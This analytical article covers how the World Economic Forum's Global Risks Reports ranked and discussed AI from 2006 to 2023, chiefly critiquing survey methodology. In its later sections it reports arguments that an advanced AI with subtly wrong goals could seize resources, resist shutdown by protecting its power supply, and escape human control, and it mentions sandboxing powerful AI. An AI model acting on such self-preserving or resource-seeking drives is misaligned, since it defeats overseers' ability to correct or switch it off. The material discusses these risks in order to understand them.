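# Artificial intelligence and technology in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Reports, 2006 to 2023

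## How the reports gathered and ranked risks

The Global Risks Report is an annual study of worldwide dangers by the World Economic Forum, the Swiss non-profit organisation that hosts business and political leaders in Davos each January. The first edition appeared in 2006. Most editions include a ranking of risks, from asset bubbles to pandemics. For more than a decade the rankings have come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, a questionnaire the Forum sends mainly to people in its own network. The reports also contain chapters by Forum staff and invited experts.

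Artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in both the survey and the chapters. The survey listed it as one example within a broad item on harm from new technologies, which respondents tended to rank well below war, climate and water shortage. Some chapter authors wrote about AI by name and at length, and they were much more worried. An edition said to have "ranked AI low" may therefore also contain a warning about AI, and the low rank applies to the broad survey item rather than to AI specifically.

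### Who made the report, and why

The report grew out of the Global Risk Network, a programme the Forum founded in 2004. According to an account reposted by the blog Governance Focus (2006), the Forum founded it because governments and companies seemed unable to respond adequately to a changing set of dangers that no single firm, industry or state could manage alone. In 2005 the network took on three corporate partners: the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, the investment bank Merrill Lynch and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

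Insurance companies remained partners in the reports as other partners changed. The cover of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009) credits Citigroup, Marsh & McLennan, Swiss Re, the insurer Zurich and the risk centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. By 2015 Marsh & McLennan and Zurich were the only corporate partners, each with a seat on the report's steering board, and Wharton, the National University of Singapore and the Oxford Martin School were academic advisers. The South Korean conglomerate SK Group joined in 2021. Insurers and brokers have a commercial interest in the risks listed because they price and sell cover against many of them.

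Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, described the aim as understanding risks more than predicting them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Re-thinking Risk at Davos* (2011), he wanted readers to see how risks evolve, how they interact and what trade-offs come with managing them.

### Survey results and chapters

Each edition combines survey results with essays on chosen topics. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) is typical, with respondents' views in the first part and essays in the second, including one on emerging technologies with a box on AI. The credits in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) show how few people wrote a given text. They list two staff members, Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, for the AI chapter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote a box for it on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's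 goals match what people want.

A box by Russell gives one specialist's judgement, while a survey rank averages the impressions of several hundred people, most of whom work on something else. Neither shows whether the other was right, and the reports sometimes questioned the survey results. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) noted that no technological risk had ranked among the most severe over ten years, and called this a possible "blind spot". The 2021 edition included a list of little-known "frontier risks", with a note that the views were those of the expert council that drew up the list, not of the Forum or its partners.

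### The survey behind the 2015 report

The Forum collected answers between mid-July and the end of September 2014. It received 1,120 responses and threw out every questionnaire that was less than half complete, which left 896. Of these respondents, 43% had also taken part the year before.

The survey respondents came from the Forum's own communities, so the results describe the views of that group, not those of experts in general or the public. Business accounted for 41.5% of respondents, academia for 18.0% and government for 8.0%. Men made up 73.9%, and Europe and North America together accounted for 55%. Economics was the most common field of expertise, at 41.3%, while technology accounted for 16.2%, or about 143 people. The Forum did not divide technology further, so specialists in machine learning and telephone networks would have been counted together.

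Respondents assessed 28 global risks. The Forum defined a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could do significant harm to several countries or industries within ten years. It classed eight of the risks as economic, six as societal, five as environmental, five as geopolitical and four as technological. Three of the technological risks concerned computer networks and data. The fourth was the misuse of technologies such as AI, 3D printing, geoengineering and synthetic biology.

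The Forum asked respondents two questions about each risk. The first was, "How likely is this risk to occur globally within the next 10 years?" The second was about the global impact if the risk did occur, and respondents were to think of impact broadly, beyond economic loss. They rated likelihood from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely") and impact from 1 ("low") to 7 ("high"). Anyone who felt unable to judge could choose "don't know".

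The published score is a simple average. For each risk, the Forum added up the scores from everyone who had rated both its likelihood and its impact, then divided by the number of those people. In symbols, with L for likelihood and M for impact:

Lᵢ = (1 / Nᵢ) × Σ Lᵢ,ₙ

Mᵢ = (1 / Nᵢ) × Σ Mᵢ,ₙ

Here i is a risk, n is a respondent, and Nᵢ is the number of respondents who scored risk i on both questions, over whom the sum is taken. Anyone who answered only one of the two questions about a risk was left out of both averages for that risk. The averages for a new technology therefore excluded people who thought it could do immense damage but would not estimate how likely that was.

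Averaging can also hide strong concern among a minority of respondents. For example, imagine that 100 people score the impact of two risks. If 90 give the first risk a 3 and 10 give it a 7, its mean is (90 × 3 + 10 × 7) / 100 = 3.4. If 60 give the second risk a 3 and 40 give it a 4, its mean is also 3.4. The two risks would sit at the same height on the Forum's chart, even though one person in ten gave the first risk the highest possible score and nobody gave the second that score.

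This is more a limit of the survey than a mistake. The World Economic Forum presented the survey as a way to get a sense of orders of magnitude where hard data were missing. Averaging the answers works tolerably well for that when opinions cluster, but badly when a few specialists regard a danger as extreme and most other people regard it as mild. The top score of 7 also had to cover both a very severe recession and the end of civilisation.

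The risks' average scores were also close together. Across all 28 risks, the mean scores on the two scales were 4.74 and 4.82. Every risk fell in the middle portion of each scale, so the Forum's chart shows only that portion. A difference of a few tenths of a point could therefore move a risk several places in the ranking.

In a separate question, the Forum asked respondents to pick the five risks that concerned them most over the next 18 months, and again over the next ten years. The Forum suspected that recent headlines were influencing the answers, an effect psychologists call the availability heuristic, and hoped that asking about two time frames would reveal it. To some extent it did, as respondents stressed war and state collapse for the short term, and water and climate for the long term. The result for each risk was the share of all 896 respondents who picked it.

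A share of this kind shows a minority's concern that a mean would obscure. If the ten worried people in the invented case all put the risk among their five, it would score 10%. But because respondents could choose only five risks, one that they all considered the sixth worst would score zero.

Respondents also named three to six pairs of risks that they thought were strongly connected. The Forum counted how often each pair came up, divided by the count for the most popular pair, and took the square root so that weaker links would still show on its map. Respondents did not mention 122 of the 378 possible pairs. These links, and a similar exercise that tied risks to long-term trends, guided the choice of essay topics. Emerging technologies could therefore be the subject of a chapter even in a year when their misuse was not in the top ten for either likelihood or impact.

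The 2015 edition includes results from a second questionnaire, the Executive Opinion Survey, in which over 13,000 executives in 144 economies chose the risks to doing business in their own country that most worried them. The survey's list of 19 risks did not include the misuse of new technologies, so the results don't show whether these executives were worried about AI.

### Changes of method up to 2023

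In the 2015 edition, the Forum wrote that the perception survey had been the base of its work since 2011, but in the preface to the 2022 edition it dated the survey to 2006. The first edition had no chart of likelihood and impact. If the 2015 account is accurate, the rankings from 2007 to 2010 came from some other process and are a poor baseline for later comparisons.

The scales changed several times after 2015. The Wharton School (2016) reported that 750 experts assessed 29 risks for the 2016 edition, still rating their likelihood and impact over ten years. The table covers four editions for which the Forum published its full scoring rules.

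| Edition | Risks | Likelihood scale | Impact scale | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 | 1 to 7, words at the ends | 1 to 7, words at the ends | 896 |
| 2017 | 30 | 1 to 7, a probability for each number | 1 to 5, a word for each number | 745 |
| 2018 | 30 | 1 to 5, a probability band for each number | 1 to 5, a word for each number | 871 |
| 2021 | 35 | 1 to 5, words at the ends | 1 to 5, words at the ends | over 650 |

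The 2017 change followed a review by survey specialists. Respondents had to decide for themselves what a 5 meant on the old impact scale, so the Forum replaced the numbers with five words, from "minimal" to "catastrophic". It kept seven steps for likelihood but tied them to probabilities, with 1 meaning below 5% and 7 meaning above 95%.

A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018) moved likelihood to five steps as well, with the lowest covering every probability under 20%. This hardly matters for most risks on the list, but respondents who thought a danger improbable but ruinous could no longer distinguish a 2% chance from an 18% chance. Under the 2018 rules, a person who marked "no opinion" on likelihood could still have their impact score counted.

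The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* added 12 risks, including digital power concentration, and merged or redefined others. For instance, it combined cyberattacks and data fraud into a single item on cybersecurity failures. It also removed the word labels from the middle of both scales because the Forum thought they might steer the answers, which reversed its reasoning in 2017. In a new question, respondents said when each risk would become a critical threat (within two years, in three to five, or in five to ten). They also ranked their three greatest concerns, which received three, two and one points.

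In 2022 the Forum began basing its main ranking on severity, meaning potential damage. The 2023 edition ranked risks by severity over two years and over ten, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) uses the same format but adds a one-year horizon.

These changes rule out many comparisons between years. The World Economic Forum warned in 2017 that "the impact results cannot be compared with those of previous years". Likelihood scores from 2018 onward cannot be compared with earlier ones either. Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem. A 4 on the seven-point scale and a 3 on the five-point scale are both midpoints, but nobody can know whether a person who chose 4 in 2014 would have chosen "moderate" if the word had been on the form. Likelihood scores from 2018 and 2021 both run from 1 to 5, but a 3 meant 41% to 60% in 2018 and whatever the respondent took it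 to mean in 2021.

Ranks are somewhat easier to compare across years than scores, because they depend only on order. But an item can drop several places when the Forum adds new risks that rank above it, even if no respondent has changed their mind. The Forum cautioned under its tables of top risks that the entries might not be strictly comparable across years. The item that contained AI also changed, from the misuse of technologies in 2015 to the adverse consequences of technological advances by 2017, a broader category that included accidents.

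The figures are most safely used to compare risks within one edition, where everyone answered the same form. Even ranks are unreliable for comparisons across the 2022 break. The severity ranking reflects only expected damage, so comparing it with the 2021 likelihood ranking cannot show whether a risk rose or fell. It also cannot be compared with the 2021 answers on timing. A large share for "five to ten years" meant that many respondents expected the threat to become critical in that period, but it did not indicate how much harm they expected.

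## Where respondents ranked harm from new technologies, and why

In the Global Risks Perception Survey, the broad item that included AI never reached the top ten for likelihood, impact or severity between 2015 and 2023. Extreme weather, failure to act on climate change, weapons of mass destruction and older digital dangers such as hacking all ranked well above it.

### The item that contained AI

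The World Economic Forum's 2015 edition called the item "massive and widespread misuse of technologies". Under that wording, the harm had to be massive and somebody had to have misused the technology. An AI system that did damage while its operators used it as intended did not clearly fit, so respondents who feared accidents more than deliberate misuse had no obvious item for that concern.

A year later, the risk had a new name. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2016), an article on that year's edition, calls it "adverse consequences of technological advances". In 2017 the Forum defined these as consequences "intended or unintended", which included accidents. The definition kept AI, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate) and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) as examples, but it no longer listed 3D printing or required the harm to be massive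 and widespread. The risk stayed out of the top ten, although the looser definition should have made it look more likely, at least to respondents who read the definition closely.

By 2023 the survey item had become "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which covered AI, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and others. Respondents had to give a single answer for all of them, even if they thought AI very dangerous and quantum computing harmless.

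The item also overlapped with others on the form. If AI put millions of people out of work, a respondent could count that under unemployment. AI-assisted hacking could go under cyberattacks, which is where the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) discussed it. In the conclusion to the 2015 edition, the Forum treated a possible arms race in autonomous weapons as a change in how states fight, which would put it under interstate conflict. Respondents may therefore have counted under the technology item only the harm from AI that they had not counted elsewhere.

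### Its place beside climate and war

The table compares the item with the highest-ranked environmental and geopolitical risks in five editions that used likelihood and impact.

| Edition | Item containing AI | Highest environmental risk | Highest geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (28 risks) | Outside both top tens | Likelihood: extreme weather, 2nd. Impact: failure of climate adaptation, 5th | Likelihood: interstate conflict, 1st. Impact: weapons of mass destruction, 3rd |
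| 2016 (29 risks) | Outside both top tens | Likelihood: extreme weather, 2nd. Impact: climate failure, 1st | Likelihood: interstate conflict, 4th. Impact: weapons of mass destruction, 2nd |
| 2017 (30 risks) | Outside both top tens | Likelihood: extreme weather, 1st. Impact: extreme weather, 2nd | Likelihood: terrorist attacks, 4th. Impact: weapons of mass destruction, 1st |
| 2018 (30 risks) | Outside both top tens | Likelihood: extreme weather, 1st. Impact: extreme weather, 2nd | Likelihood: terrorist attacks, 8th. Impact: weapons of mass destruction, 1st |
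| 2019 (30 risks) | Outside both top tens | Likelihood: extreme weather, 1st. Impact: climate failure, 2nd | Likelihood: none in the top ten. Impact: weapons of mass destruction, 1st |

The Forum printed ranks only for the top ten risks, though it plotted every risk on a chart. The exact rank of harm from new technologies in these years is therefore uncertain, and could have been anywhere from 11th to close to last.

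Respondents consistently ranked environmental risks high. In 2017 and 2018, they scored all five above average for both likelihood and impact. Price (2016), in *Reference*, reported the Forum's statement that the 2016 edition was the first in which an environmental risk topped the impact ranking. That depended partly on classification, because water crises had come first in 2015, just after the Forum moved them from the environmental category to the societal one.

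Respondents ranked geopolitical risks above new technologies less consistently. Large-scale involuntary migration, which the Forum classed as societal rather than geopolitical, topped the likelihood list in 2016 and, according to the Wharton School, rose faster than any other risk in both likelihood and impact. By 2019, no geopolitical risk was among the ten most likely. From 2017, geopolitical risks ranked above new technologies mainly because of the impact ratings for weapons of mass destruction and the likelihood ratings for terrorism.

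Harm from new technologies stayed outside the top-ten lists from 2020 to 2023, including after the Forum switched its main ranking to severity. In both 2022 and 2023, failure to act on climate change ranked first among risks over the next ten years.

### Hacking and network failure ranked higher

Respondents took some technological risks seriously. The World Economic Forum's table of past results lists the breakdown of critical information infrastructure, such as the internet and satellites, as the most likely risk of 2007, ahead of chronic disease and an oil price shock. However, that ranking may predate the survey.

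The Forum added cyberattacks to its list in 2012, and they ranked fourth for likelihood that year. In 2014 cyberattacks ranked fifth for likelihood, and infrastructure breakdown ranked fifth for impact. In 2015 data theft ranked ninth and cyberattacks tenth for likelihood, and infrastructure breakdown was among the top ten risks for impact.

Cyberattacks then rose from sixth for likelihood in 2017 to third in 2018, and data theft rose from fifth to fourth. The World Economic Forum commented that year that respondents had tended to be optimistic about technological risks, but that their concern had jumped. In 2019 cyberattacks and data theft were still in the top five for likelihood, and cyberattacks ranked seventh and infrastructure breakdown eighth for impact.

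Cyberattacks rose almost immediately to the top of the rankings, so the Forum's network of business leaders and economists was able to take a new technological danger seriously. They ranked cyberattacks high because the attacks were already happening and people could count them. The Forum cited an estimate in 2015 that cybercrime cost the United States $100 billion a year. In 2018 it reported that breaches per business had risen from 68 in 2012 to 130 in 2017, and described WannaCry, malicious software that hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which cost Merck, FedEx and Maersk around $300 million each in one quarter. Nothing comparable existed for the misuse of AI or synthetic biology.

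### The case for the respondents

The best defence of the low rank is that respondents, asked about the next ten years, answered from the evidence they had. Climate damage was visible and scientists were measuring it. In the 2015 edition the World Economic Forum reported that concentrations of three major greenhouse gases were the highest in 800,000 years, and that the number of refugees was the highest since the Second World War. The 2018 edition gave a figure of 31.1 million people displaced during 2016, 76% of them by weather-related events. War was just as concrete for respondents in the summer of 2014, a few months after the dispute over Crimea and while the Islamic State held parts of Iraq and Syria.

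The evidence of harm from AI was largely forecasts, and the forecasts disagreed. Job losses were among the most closely studied effects, yet in 2017 the World Economic Forum cited one estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from automation and another that put the figure at 9%. Given that range, a respondent could reasonably have scored floods higher.

Many respondents also thought the danger was some way off. For the 2021 edition, the Forum asked them when each risk would become a critical threat, and about half said five to ten years for the adverse consequences of technology.

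This defence works better for likelihood than for impact. In 2015 the Forum asked how much harm each risk would do if it materialised, so a speculative danger should score low for likelihood but can still score very high for impact. That year respondents ranked weapons of mass destruction second least likely of the 28 risks and third for impact. The technology item missed both top tens, even though its definition specified massive and widespread misuse. Doubt about whether such misuse would happen cannot explain a modest impact score, so respondents must also have thought, or assumed without much reflection, that it would do less damage than a water crisis or a war.

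In 2017 the Forum changed the impact question to ask about the negative impact "within the next 10 years" and dropped the words "if this risk were to materialize". A person who expected AI to become dangerous in 2040 could reasonably give it a low score for both likelihood and impact. The defence is therefore stronger for the later editions than for 2015.

### Headlines

The Forum suspected in 2015 that recent news was shaping the answers, and later results support this. Interstate conflict, which had not featured prominently in earlier editions, ranked first for likelihood in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea. By 2018 it was out of the top ten for both likelihood and impact. Infectious diseases rose to second for impact in 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and had fallen to tenth by 2018. The ten-year danger of war or epidemics probably did not change that much in three years.

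Cyberattacks fit the pattern too, since they jumped in the 2018 edition, after WannaCry and NotPetya. But the damage in the news was real and growing, and respondents were right to take it into account, since news events are often evidence of risk. Respondents may have neglected new technologies because they were biased towards recent news, or because they were responding sensibly to the lack of any disaster to report. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell which.

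Part of the 2015 survey is evidence that headlines do not fully explain why respondents ranked technology risks low. Respondents' ten-year concerns were less tied to the news than their short-term ones, but they still did not focus on technology, including AI.

The World Economic Forum offered a different guess in 2017, that respondents might rate technological risks low because innovative technology had become so common. Familiarity may well dull concern, but it explains the ranks poorly, because respondents worried more about computer networks than about synthetic biology, which was far less familiar.

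### Who answered, and what they had in mind

A shortage of technologists in the survey doesn't seem to explain how technological risks ranked, because respondents evidently did not just vote for risks in their own fields. Environmental risks led the rankings even though technology specialists outnumbered environmental ones by more than two to one in the 2015 sample, where only 6.9% gave the environment as their field, and by about two to one in 2017. Economists were still the largest group in 2017, but no economic risk made that year's top five for likelihood or impact.

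A shared outlook could still have mattered. Michele Wucker, who writes about obvious risks that people neglect, contributed an essay on bias in risk management to the 2018 report. She argued that a group whose members are too alike finds it harder to recognise danger, partly because individuals are reluctant to disturb a consensus. She also wrote that vivid events draw attention away from risks that are objectively more likely and more damaging. She was writing about boards and legislatures, not the survey. Her point about vivid events applies more easily to the survey than her point about consensus, because respondents filled in a form and did not debate.

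Forum staff criticised the respondents more directly. In 2015 they wrote that the below-average likelihood given to biodiversity loss seemed to be a misperception. In 2017 they were surprised that social instability had dropped in the rankings after a year of political upheaval, and suggested that the decision-makers on the panel might not have been attuned to it. But they added in the respondents' defence that the same people had noticed the problem, since they ranked the polarisation of societies third in a separate question about long-term trends.

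Something similar may have happened with AI. In the 2018 edition, respondents most often paired the adverse consequences of technology with high unemployment when naming the most closely connected risks. The Forum read this as concern about automation. If many respondents had automation in mind, they were scoring a gradual change in the labour market rather than a catastrophe, which would help explain why the item ranked low for impact. Others may have thought of engineered viruses or an experiment with the climate.

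There is better evidence that the item's wide scope affected its ranking. In 2017 the Forum also asked about twelve emerging technologies individually, and respondents rated AI and robotics highest for potential negative consequences. In the same survey's main ranking, AI was part of a broader item that placed outside the top ten. The two questions used different scales, so the results do not show where AI would have ranked by itself, only that respondents distinguished between technologies when asked about them separately.

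Averaging is the hardest explanation to check, because that would require the spread of the individual scores.

### AI as a separate item

In its 2024 edition, the Forum split the item into two risks, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and one covering the other frontier technologies. Respondents ranked AI very differently over the two periods.

| Edition | AI over two years | AI over ten years |
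|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th of 34 | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st of 33 | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th of 33 | 5th |

Once AI was listed separately, it rose in the ranking for the longer period but stayed near the bottom for the two-year period. The breadth of the old item does not fully explain that item's low rank; if it did, AI should have risen for both periods. News coverage does not explain the difference either. AI had been in the news constantly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but recent news should raise short-term concern most, as it did for war in 2015.

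AI reached the top six in the ten-year results even though the Forum still drew its respondents mainly from its own network and still ranked risks by combining many people's scores. This weakens the two other explanations, which are based on those practices.

The results therefore favour the respondents' view that serious harm from AI was a real risk but not a near one. They do not fully explain the earlier ranks, because the surveys of 2015 to 2019 already asked about risks over ten years, and the item containing AI still ranked outside the top ten. The 2023 item did too, even though respondents scored it for severity over ten years, the same measure that put AI sixth a year later. Between those two surveys, the Forum separated AI from the other technologies, and ChatGPT made AI familiar to almost everyone who would answer the survey.

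Both probably contributed, but the data don't show how much each did. The split must have had some effect, because the other frontier technologies remained outside the ten-year top ten in 2024 and would have lowered a combined score. The 2017 answers on individual technologies also suggest that respondents worried more about AI than about the other technologies well before ChatGPT. But respondents did not rank AI separately in 2022, so it is impossible to know how far it would have risen from the change in category alone.

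## What the reports said about artificial intelligence

The Global Risks Report 2015 included a full-page box on how AI could lead to catastrophe, nine years before the survey listed AI as a separate risk. The box appeared in a chapter on emerging technologies, which said that rules for new inventions come late and leave gaps. The 2017 report gave AI its own chapter, written by Forum staff. These texts expressed more concern about AI than the survey respondents did, but they differed on what to worry about, and the 2017 chapter played down the danger that Russell stressed.

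### Why rules come late

The 2015 chapter divides the dangers of new technologies into foreseen and unforeseen ones. The foreseen dangers include theft, the hacking of medical implants, and accidents such as the 2014 security failures at American laboratories that handled lethal viruses. The World Economic Forum thought AI and synthetic biology were especially likely to pose unforeseen dangers, because nobody can fully test a fundamentally new capability in a laboratory. It added that some of these dangers could be existential, meaning they would endanger the future of human life.

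Regulators treated similar machines differently. Airliner autopilots had long been tightly regulated, while there was no satisfactory policy for drones. Driverless cars rely on internet standards but also concern other regulators, and there was often no procedure for deciding which regulator should take charge. Public feeling also distorts priorities. The Forum gave the example of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and keeps people with dementia company. People sympathise with it so easily that they may worry less about its safety.

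Deciding when to regulate is harder. A government that acts early may stop a useful technology from developing, while one that waits may face damage it cannot reverse. The decision would be difficult even if the government could foresee the technology's effects. The Forum asked whether anyone would have approved the mass burning of fossil fuels if they had known that it would lift many people out of poverty and also change the climate.

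International agreement is slower still. Citing a November 2014 interview with Russell, the Forum wrote that it took 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical ones. Those figures are correct only if they count to the treaties of 1972 and 1993, which banned possession. The Geneva Protocol had already outlawed the use of both in war in 1925. The Forum's conclusion that it is never too early to start talking is reasonable if the count ends with the later treaties, but less compelling if it ends in 1925.

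Its remedies were rather vague. It recommended rules that change as knowledge grows, and more discussion among regulators, researchers and the public, but it proposed no particular law or institution.

### The 2015 argument about advanced AI

The AI box is credited to Bernhard Petermeier, who worked at the World Economic Forum, and Stuart Russell. They started with recent successes, such as IBM's Watson computer beating the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They conceded that a machine able to do any human job was still out of reach. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

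They cite a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and much smarter machines within a few years or decades after that. If the scientists were right, the argument goes, the change could bring enormous prosperity, or catastrophe if people handled it badly.

Petermeier and Russell thought it unlikely that a machine would suddenly become conscious and malicious, as in films. They worried that designers would give a very capable machine goals that differed subtly from the ones the designers intended. Such a machine might use every resource it could reach to pursue those goals, and people might have no more power over it than chimpanzees have over humans.

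The argument does not depend on machines having consciousness or ill will. Its least developed step is the move from a slightly wrong goal to the use of all available resources. The box supports this step only with a reference to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that a capable system would tend to seek resources and protect itself because both are useful for almost any goal.

The chimpanzee comparison illustrates that a more intelligent species tends to prevail over a less intelligent one, but it is weaker than it seems because chimpanzees did not design humans, choose their goals or test them first. It is still enough to support what Petermeier and Russell wrote, which was only that it was "not clear" people could stop such machines.

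AI scientists know far more about the subject than the Forum's usual respondents, but their forecast was also a guess about something nobody had built.

### Jobs, cars, weapons and trading

Most of the dangers in the box were nearer-term. Petermeier and Russell expected AI to replace human labour partly or fully in many occupations within a few decades. Earlier technologies had created new kinds of work, but AI might do the new jobs better than people too, so unemployment could become permanent, though they did not give a probability for this.

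A driverless car may have to choose between injuring its passengers and injuring pedestrians, and the law did not settle what redress people would have if they believed it had chosen wrongly. Several countries were also developing weapons that could select targets and fire without human intervention. Petermeier and Russell found the Geneva Conventions unclear on who would be responsible if such a weapon violated them. People would program the weapon, but it was uncertain whether human control ended once an army deployed it.

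The last example was automated trading, in which programs make millions of decisions before a person can react. According to the World Economic Forum, a "May 2012 trading event" nearly bankrupted the American broker Knight Capital. Knight's loss actually came on 1 August 2012, which is also the date of the Reuters article in the box's notes. The error may come from confusion with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Knight is also a weak example of AI, since the fault was in ordinary trading software, but it does show how much damage a program can do before anyone intervenes.

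### The existential-risk researchers

A small group of academics who studied threats to human survival contributed to the 2015 edition. Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was one of 18 people on its advisory board and wrote the box on synthetic biology. Jaan Tallinn, credited under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, sat on the Forum's council on risk and resilience, which the Forum thanked for its contribution. The Forum's staff also interviewed Russell and the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of that centre. The credits do not show whether Sandberg or Tallinn influenced the AI box.

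The Cambridge centre, usually known as CSER, called the edition lucid and found its attention to extreme technological risks encouraging. It quoted the passage on misaligned goals at length and wrote that the AI text reinforced the message of Bostrom and Russell, whom it described as its advisers.

This welcome was therefore not an outside endorsement. Russell co-wrote the box, which cites him in the third person as an authority on the core problem. Bostrom co-wrote the survey behind the forecast and wrote *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that the box cites for the possibility of catastrophe. These overlaps don't make the argument wrong, but the expert survey, the book, the box and the centre's praise came from largely the same people and should not be counted as four separate signs of concern.

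### Twelve technologies in the 2017 survey

For the 2017 edition, the Forum asked its ordinary respondents about AI more directly. They estimated how likely each of twelve emerging technologies was to bring significant benefits within ten years, and how likely it was to bring severe negative consequences. They used a seven-step scale like the one for likelihood in the main survey.

Across all twelve technologies, the mean score was 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences. The World Economic Forum translated these into likelihoods of 55% to 75% and 25% to 45%. No technology scored higher for harm than for benefit. AI and robotics, which the Forum treated as one technology, scored above average on both, as did biotechnologies and new forms of computing. The Forum's article on the results, *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*, describes AI and robotics as having by far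 the most negative consequences.

Respondents also picked the three technologies that most needed better governance. More than 40% chose AI and robotics, and more than 40% chose biotechnologies. Both were well above the average, which could be at most 25% because respondents had three picks among twelve options. The World Economic Forum (2016) published the full order in a press release that November, with AI first, biotechnologies second and energy technology third.

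Respondents did not call for better governance out of fear alone. They gave energy technology the best balance of benefit over harm of the twelve technologies, yet many wanted better governance for it. The Forum had defined governance as rules and institutions that help people maximise benefits as well as limit damage, so a respondent could choose AI in order to get more benefit from it. Respondents were also about as likely to choose biotechnologies, which were already heavily regulated, as AI, which had little regulation.

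These results are compatible with the low rank of technological harm in the main survey. Respondents ranked AI first for harm among twelve technologies, most of which they considered fairly safe. The main survey instead compared technological harm with storms, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The technology questions also had no equivalent of the main survey's impact score. A respondent could think AI more likely than 3D printing to cause severe harm and still expect a nuclear weapon to do far more damage.

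Respondents also ranked AI and robotics first among the technologies that would worsen the economic, geopolitical and technological risks on the list. They may therefore have expressed some of their concern about AI in their scores for unemployment or conflict, rather than for the technology item.

The World Economic Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017), the press release for the full report, credits AI with the greatest potential benefits of the twelve technologies, but the report itself claims only an above-average score.

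The number of respondents differs too. The November release mentions nearly 900 experts, and the January one some 750. According to the methods appendix, the World Economic Forum received 989 responses and dropped those less than half complete, which left 745, the total that the January release rounded. The November figure falls between 989 and 745 and probably dates from an earlier stage of the data cleaning, although the Forum did not explain it. "Experts" is also too strong a word for a question about AI, because only about 16% of the 745 gave technology as their field.

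### The 2017 chapter on AI

Forum staff members Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck began their chapter with the rise in venture capital for AI start-ups, from $282 million in 2011 to almost $2.4 billion in 2015. They also mentioned an open letter on AI safety from leading scientists and entrepreneurs, which they dated to late 2015, though it came out in January of that year.

The reports mainly distinguished between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI handles specific tasks, such as trading shares or keeping a car in its lane, and all existing systems were narrow. General AI would match human beings at every kind of task. The World Economic Forum described it as equivalent to "human-level awareness". The phrase was unfortunate because Petermeier and Russell had been careful to separate the danger from consciousness, and a machine could outperform people at planning without being aware of anything.

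Davis and Philbeck mostly discussed narrow AI. People were coming to rely on systems whose decisions they did not fully understand, and removing human oversight often made those systems faster or cheaper. The kind of bug that merely freezes a phone could be fatal in a weapon or a navigation system. Programs that learn from data can also pick up prejudice from it. Microsoft had shut down an experimental Twitter account that learned to make racist remarks, and Google had faced criticism over racially skewed image searches.

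Some experts wanted to run powerful AI in a "sandbox", cut off from outside networks, but this was difficult for commercial reasons. Several products, including a legal assistant called ROSS, were useful because they could search online databases.

Davis and Philbeck were pessimistic about regulation. Researchers could work anywhere, often outside established institutions, and policy-makers without specialist knowledge might not understand their work. Components that were harmless alone could also become dangerous in combination. Governments would struggle to regulate such effects before they appeared, and afterwards it might be too late, which is a worse form of the timing problem in the 2015 chapter.

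One option was to regulate the products that contain AI. The US Department of Transportation, for example, had issued 116 pages of guidance on the safety and testing of automated vehicles that did not deal with AI directly. This approach suits narrow AI, since a car already has a regulator, but it would do little about a general system that could be put to almost any use.

### Rickli on autonomous weapons

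Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, contributed a box on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. His main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Rickli argued that a weapon built on the same logic would treat a victory that killed one opponent the same as one that killed 1,000. It would then violate the legal principle of proportionality, which limits the harm an attacker may do for a given military gain.

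The example shows how an objective can leave out something that matters. It doesn't show that autonomous weapons must behave this way, because AlphaGo played as it did due to the goal its designers chose, and the designers of a weapon could give it a goal that takes casualties into account. Rickli did not discuss the harder question of whether they could do so reliably.

He also feared that swarms of cheap weapons could upset the balance of power by overwhelming an opponent's defences, which would give an advantage to whoever struck first. He credited defensive systems with keeping the peace since 1945. That is debatable, since nuclear deterrence rested largely on the threat of retaliation. But his worry would still hold if swarms could destroy the forces a country needs to retaliate.

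Rickli thought an arms race in autonomous weapons very likely and suspected that it was too late for a ban. Two years earlier, the World Economic Forum had judged that near-unanimous public support for a ban, as with landmines, would probably be easier to get for these weapons than for other technologies. Both could be right, because public support does not bind governments. States had been discussing the weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on how to proceed.

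### Russell's proposal

In his box in the World Economic Forum chapter, Russell went beyond the 2015 warning and outlined a possible solution. The usual way to build an intelligent machine, he wrote, is to give it an objective and a method for achieving it. But people rarely manage to state everything they want, and the machine may meet the stated objective in a way they would hate. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

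The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that such a machine could be switched off. Russell objected that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to protect its power supply, since it could not achieve its objective once it was off.

He proposed giving the machine the objective of satisfying what people truly want, without telling it what that is. The machine would have to learn this by watching what people do, and would stay uncertain in the meantime. This uncertainty should make it less likely to pursue a mistaken goal to the end, and might also give it an incentive to let people switch it off.

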